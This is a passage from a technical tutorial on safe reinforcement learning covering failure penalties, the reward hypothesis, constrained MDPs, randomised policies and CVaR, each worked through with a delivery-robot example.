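Neither of the delivery robot's routes avoids failure forever, so *ready* is not in the viability kernel. At $\gamma = 0.5$, a penalty of 5 puts the robot on the long route, and a penalty of five million leaves it there with the same risk of failure. **A penalty can change which policy is optimal, but it cannot create a safer policy than the model already contains.**

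If the owner adds the option of staying at the depot, with no reward and no risk, the robot stays there when $P$ exceeds 792, because the long route's value, $7.92 - 0.01P$, is then negative. So at $\gamma = 0.5$ the robot takes the short route when $P$ is below 4.2, takes the long route when $P$ is between 4.2 and 792, and stays at the depot when $P$ is above 792.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, deal with random transitions by weakening the definition of safety. They call a policy safe if it minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state, even if that minimum is well above zero. They also give a reward for unsafe states that is low enough to make every optimal policy safe in this sense. If ordinary rewards lie between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, any reward below

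$$\min\Big\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\Big\}$$

will do. Here $D$ is the largest expected number of steps that any policy takes to finish. $C$ measures control over the outcome. For each pair of policies, one takes the largest gap in their chances of a safe ending from any one starting state, and $C$ is the smallest of these gaps. If the choice of policy barely affects the risk, $C$ is close to zero and the penalty has to be huge.

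For the robot's single delivery, rewards range from 0 to 10, $D$ is 1 and $C$ is 0.09, so the formula gives a penalty above 111. The match with the satellite's figure is a coincidence. Any penalty above 12 already puts this robot on the safer route, so the formula is better read as giving a penalty that is certain to be enough, though Nangue Tasse and colleagues present their number as the exact boundary between safe and unsafe optimal policies.

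A penalty this large makes the robot minimize risk, no matter how much reward it gives up. Suppose the robot can't stay at the depot but has a third route, which gives a reward of 1 on delivery and fails with probability 0.009. For a single delivery, the robot takes this route once the penalty exceeds 6,929, giving up 87% of the long route's expected reward to cut the failure probability from 1% to 0.9%. Some owners might want that tradeoff, but a designer who picked a large penalty just to be safe would not have intended it.

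Too small a penalty can also make failure the optimal choice. In one of Nangue Tasse and colleagues' examples, an agent loses one unit of reward per step until it reaches an end state, and the unsafe end state is nearer than the goal. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is only one unit, the optimal policy is to go there to stop the losses. The agent goes to the goal only when the penalty exceeds two units.

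They also trained an agent to cross a grid containing lava, where a random action replaced the chosen one a quarter of the time. Small penalties led to more failures and large penalties slowed learning, so their algorithm adjusts the penalty as it learns.

Massiani and colleagues show that when an owner accepts a fixed, non-zero level of risk, there may be no penalty for which every optimal policy stays within that limit and performs as well as any other policy that does.

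### Can one reward express every goal?

The objection that a better reward would solve all these problems again rests on Sutton's reward hypothesis. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates it to 2004, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts it among the field's dogmas.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* distinguishes two readings of the hypothesis. The first is research advice, that the field will progress fastest by concentrating on problems with one objective. The second, which unlike the first can be proved or refuted, is that a single reward function is sufficient to express any problem.

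Bowling and colleagues establish when it holds. They start from a person's preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can reproduce these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

- **Completeness:** the person can compare any two lotteries, even if only to call them equally good.
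- **Transitivity:** if $A$ is at least as good as $B$ and $B$ at least as good as $C$, then $A$ is at least as good as $C$.
- **Independence:** mixing $A$ and $B$ with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if $B$ lies between $A$ and $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.
- **Temporal $\gamma$-indifference:** putting the same extra step in front of two histories multiplies the difference between them by that step's discount factor.

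The first four conditions are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's classical conditions for maximising expected utility. On their own they yield a kind of reward that may depend on the entire history, and the fifth removes that dependence. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) had earlier reached a similar result by requiring that past events do not affect preferences about the future. Each transition then needs two numbers, a reward and a multiplier for everything that follows.

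Ordinary safety requirements can violate these conditions. Suppose the robot's owner wants the highest expected reward on a single delivery, as long as the failure probability is at most 5%. Only the long route meets the limit, so the owner prefers it. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the robot goes out at all. With the short route, the overall failure probability is 5% and the expected reward is 4.50. With the long route, they are 0.5% and 3.96. Both routes now meet the limit, so the owner prefers the short one.

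The coin affects both plans in the same way, so this reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues construct the same kind of reversal and conclude that constrained MDPs do not always fit their notion of a goal.

This can be an argument against either the reward hypothesis or the owner's requirement. If the coin sends the robot out, it takes a route with a 10% failure probability, which the owner had just ruled out. That should seem odd to an owner who cares about each trip that actually happens, but it makes sense for a regulator who limits accidents across a whole fleet, including parked vehicles.

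Giving safety absolute priority violates continuity instead. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) considers an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, is worse than every safe alternative. No mixture that includes the bad outcome can be exactly as good as a mediocre safe outcome, so a single number cannot represent these preferences, but two numbers can. The decision maker first compares the probability of staying safe, and uses the expected reward only to break ties. This ordering is called *lexicographic* because a dictionary also sorts words by their first letter before looking at the second.

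If both numbers are discounted, a finite problem of this kind still has a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal from every state, as a plain MDP does. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that the approach suits only objectives that people refuse to trade off.

### Ranking policies or finding the best one

The answer also depends on what it means for a reward to express a task. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of task in a known environment: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies and an ordering of trajectories. For each kind, the paper shows that there are tasks that no reward function of the current state and action can express.

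For example, suppose a robot in a corridor with two sections may keep left in both or right in both, but must not change sides. If both policies are optimal, then left and right are both optimal actions in each section, so changing sides is optimal too. Adding the robot's first choice to the state solves the problem in this example.

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) say that a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies correctly, including the bad ones. They prove three results under this demanding definition.

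The first concerns tasks with several objectives. A single reward can reproduce an ordering only if the ordering comes from a weighted sum of the objectives. It therefore cannot express lexicographic priority, maximising the worst-performing objective or, except in trivial cases, maximising one objective once another has reached a threshold.

The second is about attitudes to risk. Economists model risk aversion by applying a curved function to the total reward, so that each extra unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, if one reward's total is a function of another's on every possible trajectory, that function can only rescale and shift it.

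An example from Bowling and colleagues helps explain why risk is difficult. An agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If reducing variance matters enough, it should choose the opposite of what it received, but a policy based only on the current state has no record of the first number. Here too, adding the missing information to the state can fix this.

The third result covers instructions about what must remain possible, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". Skalse and Abate call these *modal* tasks. For any one environment, the designer can work out which states the agent can return from and write a reward to match. Except in trivial cases, no single reward works in every environment. If a bridge on the robot's route closes, a reward based on the old map may not penalize entering a place the robot can no longer return from.

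We can check the first result on the robot, which can take the short route, take the long route or stay at the depot. We rank policies by safety first and expected reward second. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the values that some single reward assigns to the three options.

1. Always taking the long route has a 1% failure probability. So does taking the short route with probability 0.1 and otherwise staying, but the long route earns 7.92 and the mixture only 0.90. The ranking therefore requires $b > 0.1a + 0.9c$.
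2. If the robot takes the short route slightly less often, with probability $0.1 - \varepsilon$, it becomes safer than on the long route. The ranking now requires $(0.1-\varepsilon)\,a + (0.9+\varepsilon)\,c > b$ for every small positive $\varepsilon$.
3. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the left-hand side approaches $0.1a + 0.9c$, so $0.1a + 0.9c \ge b$. This contradicts the first step.

No choice of $a$, $b$ and $c$ works, whatever the penalty. But if the owner cares only about the best policy, any penalty above 792 gives the right one, which is to stay at the depot. Skalse and Abate's impossibility result is therefore compatible with Massiani and colleagues' theorem, which is about optimal controllers and not about how the other policies are ranked.

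If a reward function only has to make the desired policy optimal, writing one is almost trivial. As Skalse and Abate point out, a designer can make any deterministic stationary policy optimal by giving a reward of 0 to the action it chooses in each state and −1 to every other action. But the designer must already know the policy, which is what planning is supposed to find.

They focus on rankings because algorithms rarely find the exact optimum in complex environments, so the reward must also rank the policies that training might produce. With a penalty of 1,000, for example, always taking the long route is worth −2.08. Taking the short route on 5% of days and otherwise staying at the depot is worth −4.55, although it is half as likely to fail. If training stops short of the optimum, this penalty can therefore favour the more dangerous of two policies, even though it makes the optimal policy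 perfectly safe.

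## What does a constrained Markov decision process add?

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the designer records harm separately from the reward, as a second number called the cost, and sets a limit on the expected total cost. Solving the problem means finding the policy with the highest reward among those that stay within the limit. The designer can therefore set an acceptable failure rate directly, instead of guessing a penalty for failure and then checking what failure rate results. The solution also gives the penalty that corresponds to the chosen rate.

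### The definition

A CMDP consists of an ordinary MDP, cost functions $c_1,\dots,c_n$, a limit $d_i$ for each cost, and a starting distribution $\mu$, which gives the probability that a run begins in each state. Like the reward, each cost has an expected discounted total:

$$C_i^{\pi}(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\, \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, c_i(s_t,a_t) \;\Big|\; s_0 \sim \mu \Big].$$

If $V^{\pi}(\mu)$ is the expected discounted reward from the same start, the problem is

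$$\max_{\pi}\; V^{\pi}(\mu) \quad\text{subject to}\quad C_i^{\pi}(\mu) \le d_i \quad\text{for } i = 1,\dots,n.$$

The maximum is taken over all policies, including those that randomise or use the full history. A policy that meets every limit is *feasible*. With no costs, the problem reduces to a plain MDP. A cost can measure fuel, wear or time spent near people. To limit failures, the designer can assign a cost of 1 to entering a failure state and 0 to everything else, as Geibel and Wysotzki did.

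Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, call the constrained Markov decision process the prevalent formalism in safe reinforcement learning and credit it to Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Altman's book gave constrained models a unified theory, but the models themselves are older. Puterman's 1994 textbook covers constraints in a few pages of its chapter on long-run average reward. In 1989, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* solved such problems with a linear program.

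### A linear program over occupancies

The linear program works with occupancy measures. It is convenient to scale them so that they add up to one, which makes them shares of discounted time:

$$\nu^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, \mathbb{P}(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi, \mu).$$

Value is the sum of rewards weighted by occupancy, which in this scaling becomes

$$(1-\gamma)\,V^{\pi}(\mu) = \sum_{s,a} \nu^{\pi}(s,a)\, r(s,a),$$

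and the same formula holds for each cost. Value is therefore linear in the occupancy measure. If one policy's occupancies lie halfway between those of two others, then its reward and its costs lie halfway between theirs too.

Only some sets of numbers are the occupancies of a policy. The time spent in a state has to come either from runs that start there or from runs that move there from another state. As *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* sets out, this balance is the only requirement apart from non-negativity, so the CMDP becomes the following linear program in the unknowns $x(s,a)$:

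$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_a x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, x(s',a') \quad\text{for every } s,\\
& \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, c_i(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\, d_i \quad\text{for every } i,\\
& x(s,a) \ge 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ in front of $d_i$ is easy to forget, and Kushwaha and colleagues print the program without it. At $\gamma = 0.99$, leaving it out would allow a hundred times the intended cost.

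To read the policy off a solution, divide each occupancy by the total for its state:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(s,a')}.$$

If the total is zero, the policy never visits the state, so the choice of action there does not matter. The resulting stationary policy may randomise. As in a plain MDP, memory does not help, because for any policy that uses memory there is a stationary policy with the same occupancies and therefore the same costs.

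### The robot with a 5% limit

Suppose the delivery robot makes one delivery and the owner limits the failure probability to 0.05. Let $x$ and $y$ be the probabilities of taking the short and the long route. The program maximises $9x + 7.92y$ subject to $x + y = 1$ and $0.10x + 0.01y \le 0.05$. Replacing $y$ with $1-x$ turns the limit into $0.01 + 0.09x \le 0.05$, so $x$ can be at most 4/9. The reward is $7.92 + 1.08x$, which grows with $x$, so the best policy takes the short route with probability 4/9.

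| Policy | Failure probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always short | 10% | 9.00 |
| Always long | 1% | 7.92 |
| Short with probability 4/9 | 5% | 8.40 |

Always taking the short route breaks the limit, so the best deterministic policy takes the long route and earns 7.92. Randomising between the routes adds 0.48 by using the allowed risk that the long route leaves unused.

Now suppose the robot delivers until its first failure, with $\gamma = 0.5$, a cost of 1 for failing and a limit of 0.05 on the expected discounted cost. With $x$ and $y$ as shares of discounted time, the balance at *ready* is $x + y = 0.5 + 0.45x + 0.495y$, and the limit becomes $0.10x + 0.01y \le 0.025$. The solution is $x \approx 0.169$ and $y \approx 0.806$, and the robot spends the remaining 0.025 in *failed*. At the depot, it should take the short route with probability $0.169/0.975 \approx 0.174$. This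 policy is worth 15.81, compared with 15.68 for always taking the long route and 16.36 for always taking the short one.

The limit in this second problem applies to the probability that the robot fails before the service ends, if a coin toss after each delivery decides whether the service continues. An owner who wants a failure probability of at most 5% over the next ten deliveries should instead count failures over ten steps without discounting, though no policy for this robot can bring that probability below 9.6%.

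### The price of a limit

A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is a price per unit of cost. With one limit, the *Lagrangian* of a policy is its reward minus the price of any excess over the limit:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V^{\pi}(\mu) - \lambda\,\big(C^{\pi}(\mu) - d\big).$$

For a fixed multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, the policy that maximizes the Lagrangian is the optimal policy of a plain MDP with reward $r - \lambda c$. Let $g(\lambda)$ be this maximum. A feasible policy stays within the constraint limit, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward, which makes $g(\lambda)$ an upper bound on the reward of any feasible policy. The optimal multiplier is the $\lambda$ that minimizes this bound. In a finite CMDP with a feasible policy, the minimum equals the best feasible reward, a property called strong duality.

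For the robot's single delivery,

$$g(\lambda) = \max\{\,9 - 0.10\lambda,\;\; 7.92 - 0.01\lambda\,\} + 0.05\lambda.$$

When $\lambda$ is below 12, the short route gives the maximum, and $g(\lambda) = 9 - 0.05\lambda$ falls as $\lambda$ rises. Above 12, the long route gives the maximum, and $g(\lambda) = 7.92 + 0.04\lambda$ rises. The minimum is $g(12) = 8.40$, which is the value of the best mixture.

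The multiplier of 12 equals the penalty at which the robot switches routes when the owner relies on a penalty alone. In the repeated problem with $\gamma = 0.5$, the multiplier is 4.2, also equal to the penalty threshold. Solving the CMDP again gives a new multiplier whenever the problem changes. If the reward for a short-route delivery rises from 10 to 16, the multiplier for a single delivery rises from 12 to 72, but the policy still takes the short route with probability 4/9 and fails 5% of the time. With a fixed penalty of 13, the robot would switch from the long route to the short one and fail 10% of the time.

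The multiplier also measures how much the limit reduces the owner's expected reward. Each extra percentage point of permitted failure adds 0.12 to the expected reward until the limit reaches 10%, after which raising it further has no effect.

### Why the right price does not give the right policy

With a penalty weight of 12, the short route is worth $9 - 1.20 = 7.80$ and the long route $7.92 - 0.12 = 7.80$, so every mixture of the two is also worth 7.80. An ordinary MDP solver with the reward $r - 12c$ could return "always short", which breaks the limit, or "always long", which loses 0.48 in reward. Nothing in that reward favors taking the short route with probability 4/9. The solver picks the short route at any lower weight and the long route at any higher one, so no weight makes it choose the mixture.

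*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives the general argument. Applying the optimal multiplier turns a CMDP into a plain MDP with a penalised reward, and a plain MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. But in some CMDPs, every deterministic policy is either infeasible or worse than the best randomised one. Optimising the penalised reward is therefore not enough to solve these CMDPs. The constrained optimum also maximises the penalised reward, but it is tied with infinitely many other policies, most of which do not solve the original problem.

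Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice wins nothing on average whatever she does, so "always rock" is as good a reply as any. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and beat her every time. An even mixture is the only reply he cannot exploit. In the robot's problem, the price corresponds to Bob. The price should rise if the robot always takes the short route, because its cost is then over the limit, and fall if the robot always takes the long route, because its cost is then under the limit. There is no reason to change the price only when the mixture is at 4/9. To find that mixture, a solver has to use the limit itself, as the linear program does. Iterative training methods that adjust the price and the policy together have the same difficulty.

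### How much randomisation is necessary

The robot needs randomisation with only one constraint, though Kushwaha and colleagues mention it for problems that have several, which they say may need it. With $n$ constraints, some optimal stationary policy randomises in at most $n$ states.

This follows from the linear program, which has a solution at a corner of the feasible set if it has one at all. At a corner, the number of positive unknowns is at most the number of equations and limits. Here there is one balance equation per state, plus $n$ limits. Every state that the policy visits needs a positive occupancy for at least one action, which leaves at most $n$ positive occupancies for additional actions. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) extends the result to models with infinitely many states, where an optimal policy needs at most $n$ more actions than a deterministic one.

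Even so, many designers dislike randomised policies. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. Szepesvári points out that if a die decides what each visitor to a website sees, the operator will face questions about accountability and explanation. Recording the random numbers would make the decisions reproducible but would not answer those questions.

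A fixed schedule can sometimes replace the coin. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with a single limit on long-run average cost, a round-robin policy that doesn't randomise is also optimal. For example, if the owner repairs the robot for free after each failure, the robot can take the short route on four trips out of every nine. It then fails on 5% of trips in the long run and earns 8.40 per trip, the same as with the coin. The choice of route now depends on the trip's position in the cycle, so the policy is no longer stationary.

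For discounted problems, *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* constructs optimal policies that randomise only during an initial phase. Neither alternative helps with a single delivery, where the owner has to accept the coin flip or earn 7.92. Szepesvári's example shows that ruling out randomisation can lose as much as the whole gap between the best and the worst policy.

### The best policy depends on where runs start

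A plain MDP has a policy that is optimal from every starting state, but a CMDP may not. Szepesvári's example has two states, left and right. From the left, the agent can stay or move right, and from the right it can only stay. The discount factor is zero, so only the first step counts.

| First step | Reward | Second signal |
|---|---|---|
| Stay left | 0 | 0 |
| Move from left to right | 1 | −1 |
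| Stay right | 1 | 1 |

The requirement is that the second signal is at least zero on average. (This is a CMDP whose cost is the negative of the second signal, with a limit of zero.) Suppose a run starts on the left with probability $b$, and the agent stays there with probability $p$. The average of the second signal is $-b(1-p) + (1-b)$, which is at least zero when

$$p \ge \frac{2b-1}{b}.$$

Staying left earns nothing, so the agent should stay as rarely as the limit allows. If $b$ is at most 0.5, it should always move. It should stay a third of the time if $b = 0.6$, two thirds of the time if $b = 0.75$, and always if $b = 1$.

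An agent on the left faces the same choices with the same consequences in all these cases. The cases differ in how many other runs start on the right, where the second signal is positive and offsets the harm from moving. Because the limit applies to the average over all runs, the correct action in one run depends on where other runs start. If the designer misjudges how often runs start in each state, the policy can break the limit even when every transition probability is correct. For example, if the policy is computed for $b = 0.6$ but $b$ is actually 0.75, the second signal averages −0.25.

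### Finding the best deterministic policy is hard

A designer who rules out randomisation also can't use the linear program, because it returns a randomised policy whenever that achieves a higher reward. In *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (2000), Eugene Feinberg proved that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

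The proof uses Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips that visit every junction of a road network exactly once. Deciding whether a network has one is a classic hard problem. Szepesvári's version of the proof turns a network of $N$ junctions with one-way streets into a CMDP:

1. Each junction is a state, and each street leading out of it is an action.
2. The agent starts at a home junction and receives a reward of 1 each time it leaves home. The discount factor is 1/2.
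3. A deterministic stationary policy always leaves a junction by the same street. If it brings the agent home after $m$ steps, the agent repeats that loop forever and the policy is worth $1 + 2^{-m} + 2^{-2m} + \dots = 1/(1-2^{-m})$. If the agent never returns home, the policy is worth 1.
4. The loop cannot pass through another junction twice, because the agent would then be stuck in a smaller loop that doesn't include home. A policy worth exactly $1/(1-2^{-N})$ therefore visits all $N$ junctions, which makes it a Hamiltonian cycle.
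5. Two limits, one from above and one from below, force the value to be exactly that number. With four junctions, it is 16/15.

A method that could always tell whether some deterministic policy meets both limits could therefore tell whether any given network has a Hamiltonian cycle. Randomised policies avoid this problem because they can reach 16/15 by averaging, for example by mixing a loop of three junctions, worth 8/7, with a route that never returns home, worth 1. A feasible randomised policy is therefore not evidence of a Hamiltonian cycle, and linear programming can find such a policy in polynomial time. This relies on a common discount factor. Feinberg's paper shows that if the limits use many different discount factors, even finding a feasible randomised stationary policy is NP-hard.

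With a single limit, the designer can easily check whether a feasible policy exists by solving a plain MDP that minimises the cost and comparing the minimum with the limit. Finding the best deterministic policy is still hard. Suppose each run starts at one of thirty depots, chosen at random, and each depot has its own short route with its own extra reward and extra risk. A deterministic policy has to select the depots where the robot takes the short route, keeping the total extra risk within one shared limit. This is the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit, and here it has more than a billion possible selections. A randomised policy can rank the depots by extra reward per unit of risk, allow the short route from the top of the list down, and randomise only at the depot where the limit runs out.

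McMahan recently showed that approximation avoids this hardness, answering a question that had been open for nearly 25 years. The algorithm computes a deterministic policy in polynomial time that respects the limit and comes as close to the best reward as the designer specifies. It reverses the problem, minimising cost while requiring a certain amount of reward. The agent tracks how much reward it still needs, and at each step it chooses an action and a new reward requirement for each possible next state. Rounding these requirements keeps the number of cases manageable, and it loses a little reward without breaking the limit. The method handles one limit on expected cost. McMahan notes that with two or more limits, even approximation is provably hard.

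### The plan can look wrong partway through

In a plain MDP, an optimal policy is still optimal from every state it reaches. This property, Bellman's principle, lets a solver use backward induction, working from the end one state at a time. Limits on cost break the principle, because the more risk a policy takes in one state, the less it may take in others. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe (2015), in *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints*, find the same obstacle when the limit is on the probability of being in certain states at each time. Backward induction no longer works because the limit ties together the decisions in different states.

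Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) gives a CMDP whose only optimal policy violates Bellman's principle. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) work through the example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*. The process may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average. With probability 0.5, it enters a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states and the agent has no choices. Otherwise it reaches a state $y$, where the agent can choose action $a$, which earns \$10 per step, or action $b$, which earns \$20 per step and leads to bad states 10% of the time.

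Choosing $b$ would bring the overall average to 15%, so the agent has to choose $a$. But an agent that *started* at $y$ could choose $b$, since 10% is within the limit. The first agent has to give up half its income because of a region it did not enter and can no longer reach.

Chong and colleagues show that the policy is still optimal at $y$ for a modified problem with a tighter limit. The limit is tighter because the other region uses more than its share, leaving only 5% for $y$. They acknowledge that this would probably not satisfy Haviv, who objects to the form of the constraint.

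Their own example shows that a limit can also become too loose. A person wants to be broke at most 30% of the time on average, and has a small chance of winning the lottery. If that chance is below 1 in 11, the optimal plan is to squander the money after a win, because a win that rare hardly affects the average. This is worse for safety than Haviv's case, because an average limit gives the least protection in rare situations, and some of those may be the most dangerous.

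In *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Ho, Becker and colleagues call a related behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". In their example, a rover must cross a cave through one of two tunnels while keeping its expected damage to at most 5. Driving over rocks causes damage of 10. Tunnel A offers more reward but may be rocky, while tunnel B is clear.

In a simplified version, the rover first takes a noisy reading of tunnel A. Half the time the reading suggests rocks, and the expected damage in A is 8. Otherwise it is 2. The optimal policy takes tunnel A after either reading, because the average is exactly 5. So in half the runs, the rover enters A when the expected damage there is 8, although a tunnel within the limit is still available.

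The policy in this example is deterministic, so ruling out randomisation would not help. Replanning doesn't solve the problem either. If the rover replans after a bad reading, with the original limit of 5, it chooses tunnel B. It then gives up the reward that justified taking the reading, and would have done better to take tunnel B from the start. To address this, Ho and colleagues apply the limit again after every observation, which is one of several requirements stricter than a limit on average cost.

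The delivery robot has the same problem on a small scale. Suppose the coin toss selects the short route and the owner then runs the planner again with the 5% limit. The planner will output another coin toss rather than the short route.

### What the limit guarantees

A policy that solves the linear program has a total cost of at most $d$, averaged over all its possible runs. This average covers the starting state, the random transitions and the policy's coin tosses, and it is correct only if the model's probabilities are correct. The robot's single delivery has a cost of 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds, so the constraint limits the probability of failure to 5%. That limit applies before the coin toss that picks the route, and in 4 of 9 runs on average, the robot then takes a route with twice the permitted risk.

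Suppose 900 robots each make one delivery under this policy. On average, 400 take the short route and 40 of them fail, while 500 take the long route and 5 of them fail. The 45 expected failures are exactly 5% of the fleet.

When the cost can take larger values, the limit guarantees less about any single run. For example, the expected cost is 5 if one run in a hundred has a cost of 500 and the others have a cost of zero.

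The average also doesn't show how harm is distributed. Suppose repair is free after each failure. The owner could toss the coin before every trip, or toss it once and send the robot along the same route on every trip. Before the first toss, both policies have the same occupancies, so a CMDP treats them as equally good and equally safe. But under the first policy every robot fails on about 5% of its trips in the long run, while under the second, four robots in nine fail on 10% of their trips for as long as they operate.

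### Is a limit on the average good enough?

A limit on the average is reasonable when harm adds up across runs and the total matters, as it does for a regulator limiting accidents across a fleet. It also suits fuel or repair budgets, where a run that uses less makes up for one that uses more. Solving the CMDP then efficiently finds the policy with the highest reward within the limit. The owner also has a 5% limit to defend, which doesn't have to change when delivery prices do.

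The argument is weaker when each run puts different people at risk. A cyclist on the short route faces a robot with a 10% failure probability and gains nothing from the robots that took the long route. The coin flip could be called fair because nobody knows in advance which route the robot will take, but only if the same people use both routes. If the same cyclists always use the short route, they bear most of the risk despite the coin flip.

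A limit on the average over all runs is hardest to justify when the agent learns something during the run. The rover's reading carries information about the rocks, unlike the robot's coin toss, which carries none about the road. A policy that goes ahead after a bad reading relies on good readings in other runs to keep the average within the limit. Few operators would accept that explanation after an accident.

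An owner who wants the chance of failure to stay below 5% on every trip can forbid the short route. The robot then earns 7.92 per delivery instead of 8.40, and fails 1% of the time.

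## Which safety requirements go beyond a limit on average cost?

Suppose one policy has a cost of 1 in every run, and another has a cost of 100 in one run out of 100 and no cost in the others. Both average 1, so a constrained MDP with a limit of 1 allows both and ranks them only by expected reward. Many other safety requirements distinguish between the two, but not all of them favour the steady policy.

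| Measure of cost | Steady policy | Rare-disaster policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all runs | 1 | 1 |
| Average over the worst 5% of runs | 1 | 20 |
| Highest possible cost | 1 | 100 |
| Probability that the cost exceeds 5 | 0 | 1% |
| Probability that the cost exceeds 0.5 | 100% | 1% |

An owner who allows the cost to exceed 0.5 in at most 5% of runs has to choose the rare-disaster policy. This makes sense if every cost above 0.5 is equally bad, as when it means a missed deadline, but not if a cost of 100 is a hundred times worse than a cost of 1.

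### The average over the worst runs

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. Among 100 typical runs of the rare-disaster policy, the worst five have costs of 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which average 20. For a random total cost $C$, the general formula is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\, \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,\,0)\big] \Big\}.$$

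Here $\eta$ is a threshold, and the second term is the average excess over $\eta$, scaled up because only a fraction $\alpha$ of runs count. For the rare-disaster policy with $\alpha = 0.05$, the expression equals $20 + 0.8\eta$ when $\eta$ is between 0 and 100, so the minimum is 20, at $\eta = 0$.

CVaR depends on how bad the worst runs are, while a chance constraint limits only the probability of a bad event. If the disaster costs 10,000 instead of 100, the CVaR rises from 20 to 2,000, but the probability that the cost exceeds 5 is still 1%. A limit on CVaR also implies a chance constraint, because if the CVaR at 5% is at most $d$, the cost exceeds $d$ in at most 5% of runs.

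For the delivery robot's single trip, CVaR gives no information beyond the failure probability, because the cost can only be 0 or 1. It is more informative over ten deliveries with free repair after each failure. On the long route, the robot fails 0.10 times on average over all runs and 1.09 times on average over the worst 5%. On the short route, the averages are 1.00 and 3.29.

Planning with CVaR is harder than planning with an average. Another unit of cost counts only once the total has passed the threshold $\eta$, so the planner must track the total so far and also search for the best $\eta$.

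### Seven kinds of constraint

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven common constraints. All leave the reward objective unchanged and restrict the policies the agent may use. In the table, $d$ and $d_t$ are limits on cost, $\delta$ is a permitted probability, and each run goes from step $0$ to step $T$.

| Constraint | Formula | Plain reading |
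|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\big] \le d$ | The total is within budget on average |
| Expected visits to unsafe states | $\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{I}(s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}})\big] \le d$ | The agent spends little time in unsafe states on average |
| Joint chance constraint | $\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } t\big] \le \delta$ | Few runs ever enter an unsafe state |
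| Expected cost at each step | $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s_t,a_t)] \le d_t$ for every $t$ | At every step, the average cost across runs is within that step's limit |
| Almost-sure total cost | $\mathbb{P}_\pi\big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t) \le d\big] = 1$ | Every run stays within budget |
| Almost-sure cost at each step, fixed limit | $\mathbb{P}_\pi[c(s_t,a_t) \le d] = 1$ for every $t$ | No single step ever costs more than $d$ |
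| Almost-sure cost at each step, changing limit | $\mathbb{P}_\pi[c(s_t,a_t) \le d_t] = 1$ for every $t$ | No step ever costs more than the limit for that step |

$\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Expected visits are a special case of expected total cost, with a cost of 1 in every unsafe state. A limit that changes from step to step can represent, for example, a speed limit that changes along a road.

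A limit on expected cost at each step prevents a policy from concentrating its cost in one step, but it still averages over runs. If the steady policy and the rare-disaster policy incur all their cost at the same step, the expected cost of that step is 1 under both. The almost-sure constraints allow the steady policy and rule out the rare-disaster policy at any limit from 1 up to just below 100.

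Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many critical requirements in practice must hold with certainty at every step. A robot holding a glass, for example, should release it only over a stable surface, and careful handling earlier in the run does not make up for dropping it.

An almost-sure constraint is practical only if the agent can control the quantity it limits. The delivery robot can keep its speed below a limit on every trip, but both of its routes carry some risk of failure, so an almost-sure ban on failure would keep it at the depot. Wachi and colleagues note that almost-sure constraints usually give more safety and less reward.

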